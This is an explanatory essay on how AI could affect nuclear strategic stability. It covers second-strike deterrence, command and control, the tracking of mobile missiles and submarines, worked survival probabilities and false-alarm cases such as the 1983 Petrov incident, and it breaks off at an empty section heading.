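# AI and nuclear strategic stability

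## How nuclear deterrence works and where AI enters it

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race to build new weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Peace among them depends partly on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and partly on leaders' ability to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help an attacker find a defender's hidden missiles and submarines, change the warnings and advice that reach leaders, or automate steps toward a launch. Some uses would make nuclear war more likely, though others, such as more reliable warning systems, might make it less likely. Some scholars think the danger is overstated.

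### Why a second strike deters

Deterrence is the use of retaliatory threats to dissuade an adversary from attacking. The threat fails if the adversary knows it could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons in a single attack. Nuclear powers therefore maintain retaliatory forces that are hard to find, chiefly missile submarines and mobile land-based missiles. Strategists call retaliation with the surviving weapons a second strike.

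Only a few launchers need to survive a first strike to deter an attacker. In a hypothetical case, a state has 100 launchers, and an attacker can destroy each of them with 90 per cent probability. On average, ten survive. If the fate of each launcher is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Few leaders would risk their cities on those odds. But this calculation depends heavily on independence. If the attacker has a single tracking system that can locate every launcher, nearly all the strikes succeed or fail together, and the chance that no launcher survives could be much higher. This is one reason better surveillance matters so much to strategic stability.

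When both sides have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other and neither can prevent it. This condition, called mutual assured destruction, can be stable. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) explains that if each side trusts its own ability to retaliate and its rival's, neither needs a bigger arsenal or is under pressure to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its missiles. Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that both superpowers nevertheless hoped to escape this condition, the Americans through missile defence and the Soviets through civil defence.

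Geist and Lohn divide strategic stability by time scale. First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without seriously fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to escalate once a confrontation has begun. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit, so neither has reason to rush to build weapons.

These goals conflict, as automatic retaliation shows. If a state built a machine that fired its whole arsenal as soon as sensors registered a nuclear explosion on its soil, a surprise attack on that state would be pointless, even one that killed its leaders. First-strike stability would therefore be excellent. But in a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, with both sides moving nuclear forces to show resolve, one accidental detonation or faulty sensor would start an all-out war that nobody chose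 or could stop. The rival may also see the machine as a threat and arm in response. Launch under attack, a policy of firing missiles on warning of an incoming strike and before it lands, involves a milder version of the same tradeoff.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people and links that detects an attack, informs leaders and carries their orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American system's "always/never" rule that the weapons must always work as ordered and never work without the president's explicit authorization.

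Public debate often uses "AI" to cover very different kinds of software. Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can trace why. Machine-learning systems find patterns in large sets of examples. They handle messy data better, but even their designers often cannot explain a particular result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are machine-learning systems that can summarize reports, draft plans and work through long chains of steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes the AI now entering NC3 as narrow: tools for one bounded task each, many of them rule-based or built on older statistical methods.

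The chain begins with satellites and radars that watch for missile launches. Rule-based software has long been used to identify a launch, compute the trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Machine learning could pick out signals that the older programs miss, and could let a surveillance drone sort its data on board.

Officers then have to judge whether the signals mean an attack, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he rightly dismissed a warning of five American missiles. NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, has a system named Pathfinder that combines previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Boulanin and colleagues think machine learning could also help at this stage by searching intelligence for signs that a rival is preparing its nuclear forces.

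If the warning appears to be real, the leader needs advice. In the United States, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders advise the president, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has helped to select possible targets beforehand. Language models would bring the largest change at this stage, because older software could not write or argue. Mishra and Reiner expect that within four or five years military systems will generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds. A president would still choose among the options, but software would have helped to write them.

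States differ in who can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president has sole authority. In India, a Political Council under the prime minister holds it, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026). In China, the Central Military Commission decides, and its orders would probably go straight to the launch units. Most nuclear-armed states have policies that require human judgment in this decision, so AI would influence it mainly through earlier steps.

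The order must next reach submarines, bombers and missile crews, possibly despite jamming, cyberattacks and nuclear explosions. Machine learning could detect intruders in the network or counter the jamming, and long-endurance drones could relay messages if satellites failed. Boulanin and colleagues describe how attackers could also use AI to fake audio or video orders lifelike enough to trick weapon crews into launching or into ignoring a real command.

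The last step is the launch. Ballistic missiles have always flown under automatic control once they leave the silo or submarine. Machine learning could help to steer hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in flight. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed undersea drone, would have to navigate alone because operators cannot control it remotely in deep water.

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues doubted that machine learning would soon transform the command part of this chain. They argued that rule-based programs were good enough for further automation and that the newer algorithms were too unpredictable for a system in which one error could be fatal. Nuclear forces also change slowly. The US military reportedly coordinated nuclear operations with 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

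### How the debate began

In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published Geist and Lohn's report, the first widely cited statement of how AI might upset nuclear stability. The report is based on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, which looked ahead to 2040.

Sixteen people met in Santa Monica for the first workshop. They imagined future confrontations, including ones with a China that had as many strategic weapons as the United States and Russia, and a Pakistan that had used tactical nuclear weapons to force an Indian army to withdraw. Then they asked which uses of AI would tempt the states involved. The second workshop brought 19 participants to San Francisco, including prominent AI researchers, and produced the sharpest disagreement. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group,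 which included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks in which one learns to make fakes that fool the other), thought that the side being tracked could always deceive the tracking software. The third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, many from policy work. They considered how to defeat such tracking and proposed attacking the sensors and communications links rather than the AI.

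Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability. They did not agree on how or why, and Geist and Lohn sort them into camps:

- **Complacents** thought the dangerous tasks too hard for AI even in 2040. Data on hidden launchers would be too scarce and decoys too good.
- **Alarmists** expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable or to upset the balance in some other way. Some would have kept algorithms out of every nuclear decision.
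- **Subversionists** started from the ease with which an adversary can fool machine learning, by hacking it, corrupting the data it learns from or manipulating its inputs.

In the Subversionist view, the effect on stability depends on which enemy system a state believes it can subvert. Stability improves if the state is sure it can blind its enemy's tracking system, because it regains trust in its own second strike. But if it is sure it can fool the enemy's warning system, it may decide that a first strike would work.

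Geist and Lohn's central claim is that a capability can be destabilizing merely because a rival believes it works. No government can inspect its adversary's tracking software, so a cautious one plans for the possibility that the software works. It may build more weapons, adopt a policy of launch under attack or, in the worst case, strike before it loses the ability to. Geist and Lohn see Russia's Sarmat missile as an example. In their reading, Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles, came to fear that they would not survive, and returned to large missiles in fixed silos, which it may have to fire during an attack or lose. This account of Russia's motives is an inference, though a plausible one. The central claim is also rather too broad, because almost any technology can frighten somebody, and Geist and Lohn give no test for which fears would change a government's behavior.

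Geist and Lohn thought AI could also improve stability. More reliable early warning would reduce the danger of retaliation after a false alarm. They even considered a government sharing its advisory algorithm with an enemy. The enemy would then know which actions would bring escalation, but also how far it could safely go. Participants expected the worst period to come just after a new capability appeared, before anyone understood its faults.

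These findings are the judgments of workshop participants (about 50 attendances in total), not measurements. Geist and Lohn concede that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than their colleagues, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented.

Some forecasts of AI progress have held up better than others. In a companion article, Lohn and Geist (2018), *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, called the AI of the day impressive but specialized, which was fair. The RAND report's main evidence of progress is a program that had beaten the world champion at the board game Go. Given that result, Geist and Lohn thought it "not unreasonable" that by 2040 an AI might play parts of a military wargame at superhuman level, after which commanders would start to trust its advice. General-purpose systems that plan and carry out complex work arrived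 far sooner, and armed forces began using AI in planning before it reached superhuman level at wargaming. The plateau that a few participants predicted has not come. Geist and Lohn also set aside superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, reasoning that most experts did not see it as imminent and that it would make nuclear questions trivial anyway. It is harder to set aside now. Other premises still hold: nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange to train a system on, and every opponent has a motive to deceive it.

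The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) widened the inquiry with a two-year project that ended in June 2020 and produced the study by Boulanin and colleagues. The project's workshops drew on experts from Europe, East Asia, South Asia and the United States. The study examined eight nuclear-armed states individually, leaving out Israel, which does not declare its arsenal. All eight had made AI a priority, but none had published much about how it planned to use AI in its nuclear forces.

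Boulanin and colleagues argued that the effect depends on who adopts the technology, a point the RAND report had only touched on. If a dominant power uses AI to strengthen its forces, a weaker rival may lose confidence in its second strike. If the weaker side gains, or the two are roughly equal, AI may strengthen mutual vulnerability and so help stability. They also explained why AI causes suspicion more readily than a new missile does. AI is a component of many systems and inspectors cannot count it, so even a rival's civilian investment may look threatening years before any weapon exists. Yet they found it hard to imagine AI triggering a nuclear war unless political tension and poor communication contributed at least as much.

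### What is publicly known in 2026

American officials now talk openly about AI in NC3. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner take this as a sign of momentum, though Cotton also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which implies that much of the adoption was still to come.

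In a survey SIPRI published in February 2026, Saalman finds more documented use of AI in the United States than in China or India. The best-documented American uses are peripheral to the nuclear enterprise. The agency that maintains the warheads uses AI in modelling and simulation, and OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would have access to its models for work that includes nuclear weapons security. Drones collect data on the surface of B-52 bombers to speed up maintenance. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI for the Trident submarine missile, and the guidance system of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt.

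In November 2025, China's government wrote about improving early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but did not say what part AI plays. Researchers at a Chinese air force academy have reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders. In India, manufacturers use AI in producing nuclear-capable missiles, but Indian envoys have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman. Much of the survey has to rely on trade journals, news reports and company material, and many of its entries describe how AI could improve a weapon, without proof that anyone has installed it. A system's absence from these sources is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist, since governments classify most of what matters in NC3.

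In its 2022 posture review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, meaning that the system cannot act until a person decides. Cotton repeated the promise in 2025. The Trump administration published no new review that year, and Saalman considers it unclear whether the 2022 wording still stands, although nobody has explicitly overturned it.

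The most recent outside assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026), says nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. This is compatible with the talk of momentum, since officials can grow more willing to discuss a technology well before they make it a priority. AI outside nuclear systems can still add to nuclear risk. According to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, it can shorten the time leaders have to decide, push them towards action with recommendations they cannot examine, and threaten the forces they count on for a second strike.

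## Finding and destroying mobile missiles and submarines

A disarming strike tries to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. It is the most ambitious form of counterforce, which means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The main obstacle is now weapons that move, on trucks or under the sea, because attackers know where missile silos are and can now hit them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017.

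To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker has to collect sensor data, detect something that might be a launcher, identify it, track it continuously and strike before it moves out of reach. In the late 1980s, the United States tried to automate part of this process with the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), which was aimed at Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn describe it as an early use of AI for counterforce. Its rule-based expert systems would have turned reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. SAPE would not have controlled any weapons, and it depended on other systems to find the launchers, which is the work where machine learning is now most promising.

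### Missile trucks

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that drive from one hiding place to another. Software can find a truck only if a sensor has observed it, so the search depends first on coverage. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, show how much coverage has improved. Two of the French SPOT satellites, a series first launched in 1986, could photograph a given place once a day. The company Planet has 21 small SkySat satellites that average six visits a day, in much finer detail, and it plans to reach 30. But six visits leave gaps of about four hours, in which a truck at 40 km/h could cover 160 km. Crews can also move at night or under cloud, when ordinary cameras are of little use and the attacker needs radar.

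AI's clearest contribution is to detection and identification. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Machine learning could sort this material far faster, and photographs from military parades could help to train it. But those photographs show clean launcher trucks in the open, while crews in the field hide theirs under nets and bridges or in tunnels. The attacker also seldom learns whether a suspected launcher was real, so confirmed examples from the field are scarce.

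Tracking is harder, because an image goes out of date within minutes. Suppose a satellite spots a truck just as the attacker fires, the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the truck drives away at 40 km/h. The truck could then be anywhere within 20 km of where it was spotted, an area of π × 20², or about 1,260 square km. Roads and terrain would reduce this area. If each warhead destroyed any truck within 3 km, a figure chosen only for this example, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover the full circle.

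The area the truck could be in grows with the square of both its speed and the time it has to move. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, that area would be only 140 square km. If the truck drove at 60 km/h during a 30-minute flight, it would be about 2,830 square km. A defender can therefore gain a lot simply by using faster trucks, and an attacker wants both recent data and fast missiles.

In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each missile truck's position, and used those estimates to plan nuclear attacks. He found that tracking the trucks would require at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that were cheap or already available could still defeat it. The cost estimate may now be too high, since Fetter and Sankaran put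 the cost of lifting a kilogram into orbit at about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket. But countermeasures would remain available even if satellites became cheaper. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, decoy trucks and, in a war, attacks on the satellites, which would open gaps in coverage for the real trucks to move through.

Drones could fill some of the gaps between satellite passes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how drones and autonomous systems might follow trucks in near real time. These systems would have to operate deep inside the territory of a nuclear power with air defences, so this is more plausible against North Korea than against Russia or China.

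### Missile submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it on the way. Shipping is also making the background noisier while submarines get quieter. Winter-Levy points out that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other.

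AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from several kinds of sensor. Sonar might pick up a trace of noise, a magnetic detector might register the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite might spot a slight wake on the surface. An American naval research programme, Task Force Ocean, sought to build ocean datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking. AI can extract more information from weak signals, but only if those signals reach a sensor.

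Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, believes a much larger sensor network could overcome this. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes radar satellites to find the wakes of moving submarines and lidar satellites, which measure depth with pulses of light, to find stationary ones. Radar shows a wake only in certain conditions. Lidar needs clear weather and reaches about 200 metres down, which Pimpale says covers typical operating depths. Both give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. Winter-Levy doubts that this is practical, because most such drones have low endurance and limited ability to communicate covertly, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number.

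Lieber and Press write that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during periods of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy had an advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s but thinks it never came close to being able to carry out a disarming strike. Both accounts can be true, because destroying an arsenal takes more than trailing the submarines at sea.

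Navies can also counter the sensors used to find submarines by jamming or sabotaging them, or by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China generally keep their submarines nearer home and can protect them with their own sensor networks. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

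### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
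| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who wants to be 95 per cent sure of destroying every launcher needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure of destroying each one. That standard is very demanding for software that nobody can test against the real target.

At the opposite extreme from independence, the fate of every launcher depends on the same factor, such as whether the attacker's software can tell trucks from decoys. The attack then destroys either all 50 launchers or none. If the software has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance of destroying every launcher is 95 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under independence, but there is also a 5 per cent chance of a second strike by the entire force. The average number of survivors is 2.5 in both cases. A real attack would fall somewhere between the two. A defender can make the outcomes more independent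 by hiding weapons in several different ways, since an attacker who can follow trucks still has to find submarines.

The last column of the table matters because strategists disagree about what counts as success. The most common view among academics is that a few surviving weapons are enough to make an attack pointless. The rival view, damage limitation, is that destroying most of an enemy's arsenal is worthwhile because losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. Winter-Levy says this has long been US government policy. If each launcher has a 0.99 chance of being destroyed, an attacker who insists on no survivors faces a 40 per cent risk of failure, while one who would accept up to two faces a risk of about 1 per cent. AI could therefore make a strike look attractive to some leaders long before it could reliably destroy every weapon. But a single missile submarine can carry as many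 as 200 warheads, so if one survived, the attacker could lose far more than two cities.

### Whether second strikes stay secure

Lieber and Press believe that better accuracy and sensors are eroding the security of nuclear arsenals. The American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but Lieber and Press point to the radar satellites, drones and ground sensors that came later. They conclude that further cuts to nuclear arsenals could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy. They still expect powerful states to be able to protect their forces, but they expect weaker states with small arsenals to struggle.

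Lieber and Press's argument is strongest for silos, where they have figures for accuracy, and weaker for hidden weapons. *New Era or New Error?* (Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, 2019) objected that they had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are vulnerable. The Cold War cases do little to answer this objection because they concern Soviet submarines, which were noisier.

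To succeed, an attacker must stop the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, missile trucks and silos, intercept any remaining missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main barrier to the technical tasks, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then build satellites and interceptors faster than its rival could afford to respond.

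Missile defence currently favours the attacker. An interceptor has less than 30 minutes to hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but only if it learns from reliable data. A rival that knows it is being watched can corrupt that data by staging misleading missile tests.

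In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of the interceptor that stops it a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even that looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 per cent of their spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from manufacturing and components, where some savings may be possible. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

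An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani count more than 150 separate systems in American nuclear command, control and communications. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts, but it would do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which is harder to destroy than to find. Cyberattack is the most uncertain part of their case. They argue that states defend these networks heavily, that an attacker who keeps long-term access risks being discovered, and that an attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war. British submarines also carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed.

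Pimpale, who is otherwise much more worried, also thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely. Both sides see delay or confusion as the more realistic danger, and Pimpale cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities. Delay would matter most to a state that relies on launching its silo missiles before they are hit, and less to one with undetected submarines, which can launch later.

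Edward Geist, co-author of the RAND report, thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* stresses deception, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes the idea as AI being a "fog of war machine". The defender has the easier task because it only needs to create doubt, while the attacker needs near certainty. Decoys, false signals and manipulated inputs can create doubt, often without advanced technology. But deception prevents an attack only if the attacker suspects it. A leader who trusted a false picture might order a strike that failed, and both countries would suffer a nuclear war.

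On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that a reliable disarming strike against the United States, Russia or China is a long way off, but their argument assumes that the defender has time to respond. They concede that very rapid AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability", and that a rival might not notice if the United States became much better at analysing data it already had. By contrast, the satellites and interceptors Pimpale discusses would be visible years before they were ready. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to absorb a breakthrough than engineers take to make one, and notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends as much on the leaders involved as on the technology.

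### How Russia and China respond

Geist and Lohn reported in 2018 that Russia and China both seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI against their retaliatory forces. Russian military analysts had debated their country's vulnerability in their own press for years, and they tended to assume the worst about American capabilities. AI is only one part of this fear. When President Putin explained Russia's new weapons in May 2026, he spoke of the need for a "strategic balance of power and parity" and stressed the ability to get past missile defences (Defaiya, *Russia Conducts Successful Test of “World’s Most Powerful” Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, 2026).

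Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, writes that Russian doctrine uses "strategic deterrence" more broadly than Western governments do, to include military and non-military pressure in peace and war. Washington may therefore mistake a Russian move meant to deter for aggression, and Zatsepina expects AI systems built on these different assumptions to make such misreadings more likely.

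Russia's most unusual response is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed undersea drone. Russian television showed a slide about it in November 2015, which most Western observers took for a deliberate leak. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). Russia intends it to attack coastal targets after the first exchange of a nuclear war, and missile defences could not stop it because it never leaves the water. Since no operator could control it in deep water, it would have to navigate and avoid anti-submarine forces by itself.

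Russia announced a test of its Poseidon drone on 29 October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). Putin said that a submarine had launched the drone and that its reactor had run for "a certain period of time". He did not say that it had found its way across an ocean or evaded anything, the tasks that would need AI. In May 2026 he told officials that work on Poseidon was in its final stage, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August and reportedly has room for six. Russian military experts cited by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) expect the navy to receive the submarine within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

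Poseidon should strengthen deterrence against a surprise attack, if it works. It would take three to four days to travel 10,000 km at the 110 to 130 km/h these experts estimate, so it is useless for destroying an enemy's missiles before they can fire. It looks worse for stability in a crisis. One of the experts says it could wait in the ocean and start its mission on receiving a signal, which would leave a nuclear weapon at sea with no crew to notice a fault or question an order. It might also arrive after a ceasefire if Russia could not contact it during the voyage.

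Russia's other answer is the Sarmat, the large silo-based missile whose strategic drawbacks Geist and Lohn had identified. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports a second successful test on 12 May 2026 and a plan to deploy the first regiment by the end of the year. Russia has worked on a defence system called Mozyr' that would make incoming warheads explode slightly too far from the silo to destroy it. If Mozyr' worked, Russia would be under less pressure to launch its Sarmats on warning.

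Chinese analysts were studying the tracking problem well before the current wave of AI. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007), at Tsinghua University, examined whether a proposed American space radar could track China's truck-mounted DF-31 missile. Li doubted that the radar could follow the missiles persistently and suggested ways for the Chinese military to defend them. But Li concluded that their survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large.

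China has since been building a larger arsenal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) wrote that it was on course to grow from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Fear of losing the ability to launch a second strike would explain this growth, but so would a desire for equal status with the United States, and warhead numbers alone are not enough to determine how much AI has contributed.

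More launchers make a disarming strike harder. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all falls from 60 per cent with 50 launchers to 37 per cent with 100. Extra warheads on the same launchers would not reduce that chance, and extra silos would reduce it less than extra trucks or submarines. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) identifies building more weapons as one way to offset better tracking, but the United States may well respond with more weapons of its own, leading to an arms race. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

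Launch under attack is tempting because it is quicker and cheaper than building a new force. It makes a first strike less likely to succeed, because the attacker's warheads may land on empty silos. It also requires a leader to act on warning alone. Other ways of protecting a second strike carry similar risks. Winter-Levy mentions commanders who send fewer signals to avoid interception, and governments that let lower-ranking officers authorize a launch.

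*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. If so, the greatest danger may come from the states that feel most exposed to their rivals' tracking systems, whether or not those systems work. These states have the strongest reason to speed up their warning and launch procedures, and a missile flight time of 30 minutes or less leaves them very little time to discover a mistake.

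## False alarms, decision time and AI advice in a crisis

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and much of that time passes before a leader can decide. In an illustrative timeline, satellites take two minutes to report the launch, officers take five to assess it, and aides take three to get the leader and advisers on a call. The leader must order a launch at least eight minutes before impact for the silo missiles to escape, which leaves 12 minutes to decide. If a submarine near the coast fires a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the leader has no time to decide, because the other steps take 18.

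Only a state that plans to launch under attack has to meet this timetable. Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders in other situations may have days or weeks to deliberate.

### The Petrov incident and two American alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that an American missile was heading for the Soviet Union, and then reported four more. The data came from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

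The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack and that Petrov had less than ten minutes to assess it. He decided the warning was false because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave most of the Soviet arsenal available for retaliation. He also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because the radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have picked up real ones only some minutes later. According to an account in the National Security Archive, Petrov could relax only after the supposed missiles would have hit, about 23 minutes later.

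Investigators traced the alarm to a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' orbits. Engineers later corrected the fault by cross-checking against a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not recording the incident in the duty log. Accounts differ on whether he told them about the alarm that night. His job was to report, and other people would have had to decide on a launch, so it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But a confirmed warning would have reached leaders who already feared an American attack.

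The 30 computer checks were weaker evidence than they seemed. If they all used the same satellite data, an error in that data could have led them all to the same wrong result.

American systems had produced similar scares. In November 1979, a training tape simulating a Soviet attack ended up in a live warning computer. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data a real attack would produce (Lin, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). His conclusion depends on where the software gets its data. Officers resolved the 1979 alarm by checking directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Software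 with its own connection to those sensors could have made the same check.

### How often an alarm would be real

If attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours without an attack. Ten million hours would contain 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and give 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 50 per cent would be real.

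One attack every 10,000 hours is roughly one every 14 months, which is far too high a rate for peacetime. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rate.

| Chance of attack in a given hour | Alarm is real, with 1 false alarm per 1,000 hours | Alarm is real, with 1 false alarm per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

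The same alarm should be much more convincing in a severe crisis than in calm times, if the crisis has really made an attack more likely. But leaders who wrongly believe that an enemy is about to strike will be too ready to believe a false alarm.

A second sensor that fails for different reasons helps more than a tenfold improvement in the first. If radar had the same error rates as the satellites, and their errors were independent, the probability that an attack was real would be 99 per cent after an alarm from both, compared with 9 per cent after an alarm from the satellites alone. If an AI system merged all the evidence into one score, a leader who saw only that score would not know whether two sensors had agreed or the software had counted the same evidence twice.

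Nobody can fully test how accurate an AI warning system would be. Developers can measure false alarms, because warning systems constantly record periods when nothing happens. They can also train the software to recognize a launch using recordings of missile tests and space launches. But no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at a nuclear-armed rival, so no recordings exist of a real attack, with its decoys and jamming. Developers have to simulate one, and the software learns their assumptions about how the enemy would behave. Petrov also relied on an assumption, that an attack would be massive. It came partly from his training, and it would have misled him if the Americans had started with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

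### What AI could improve

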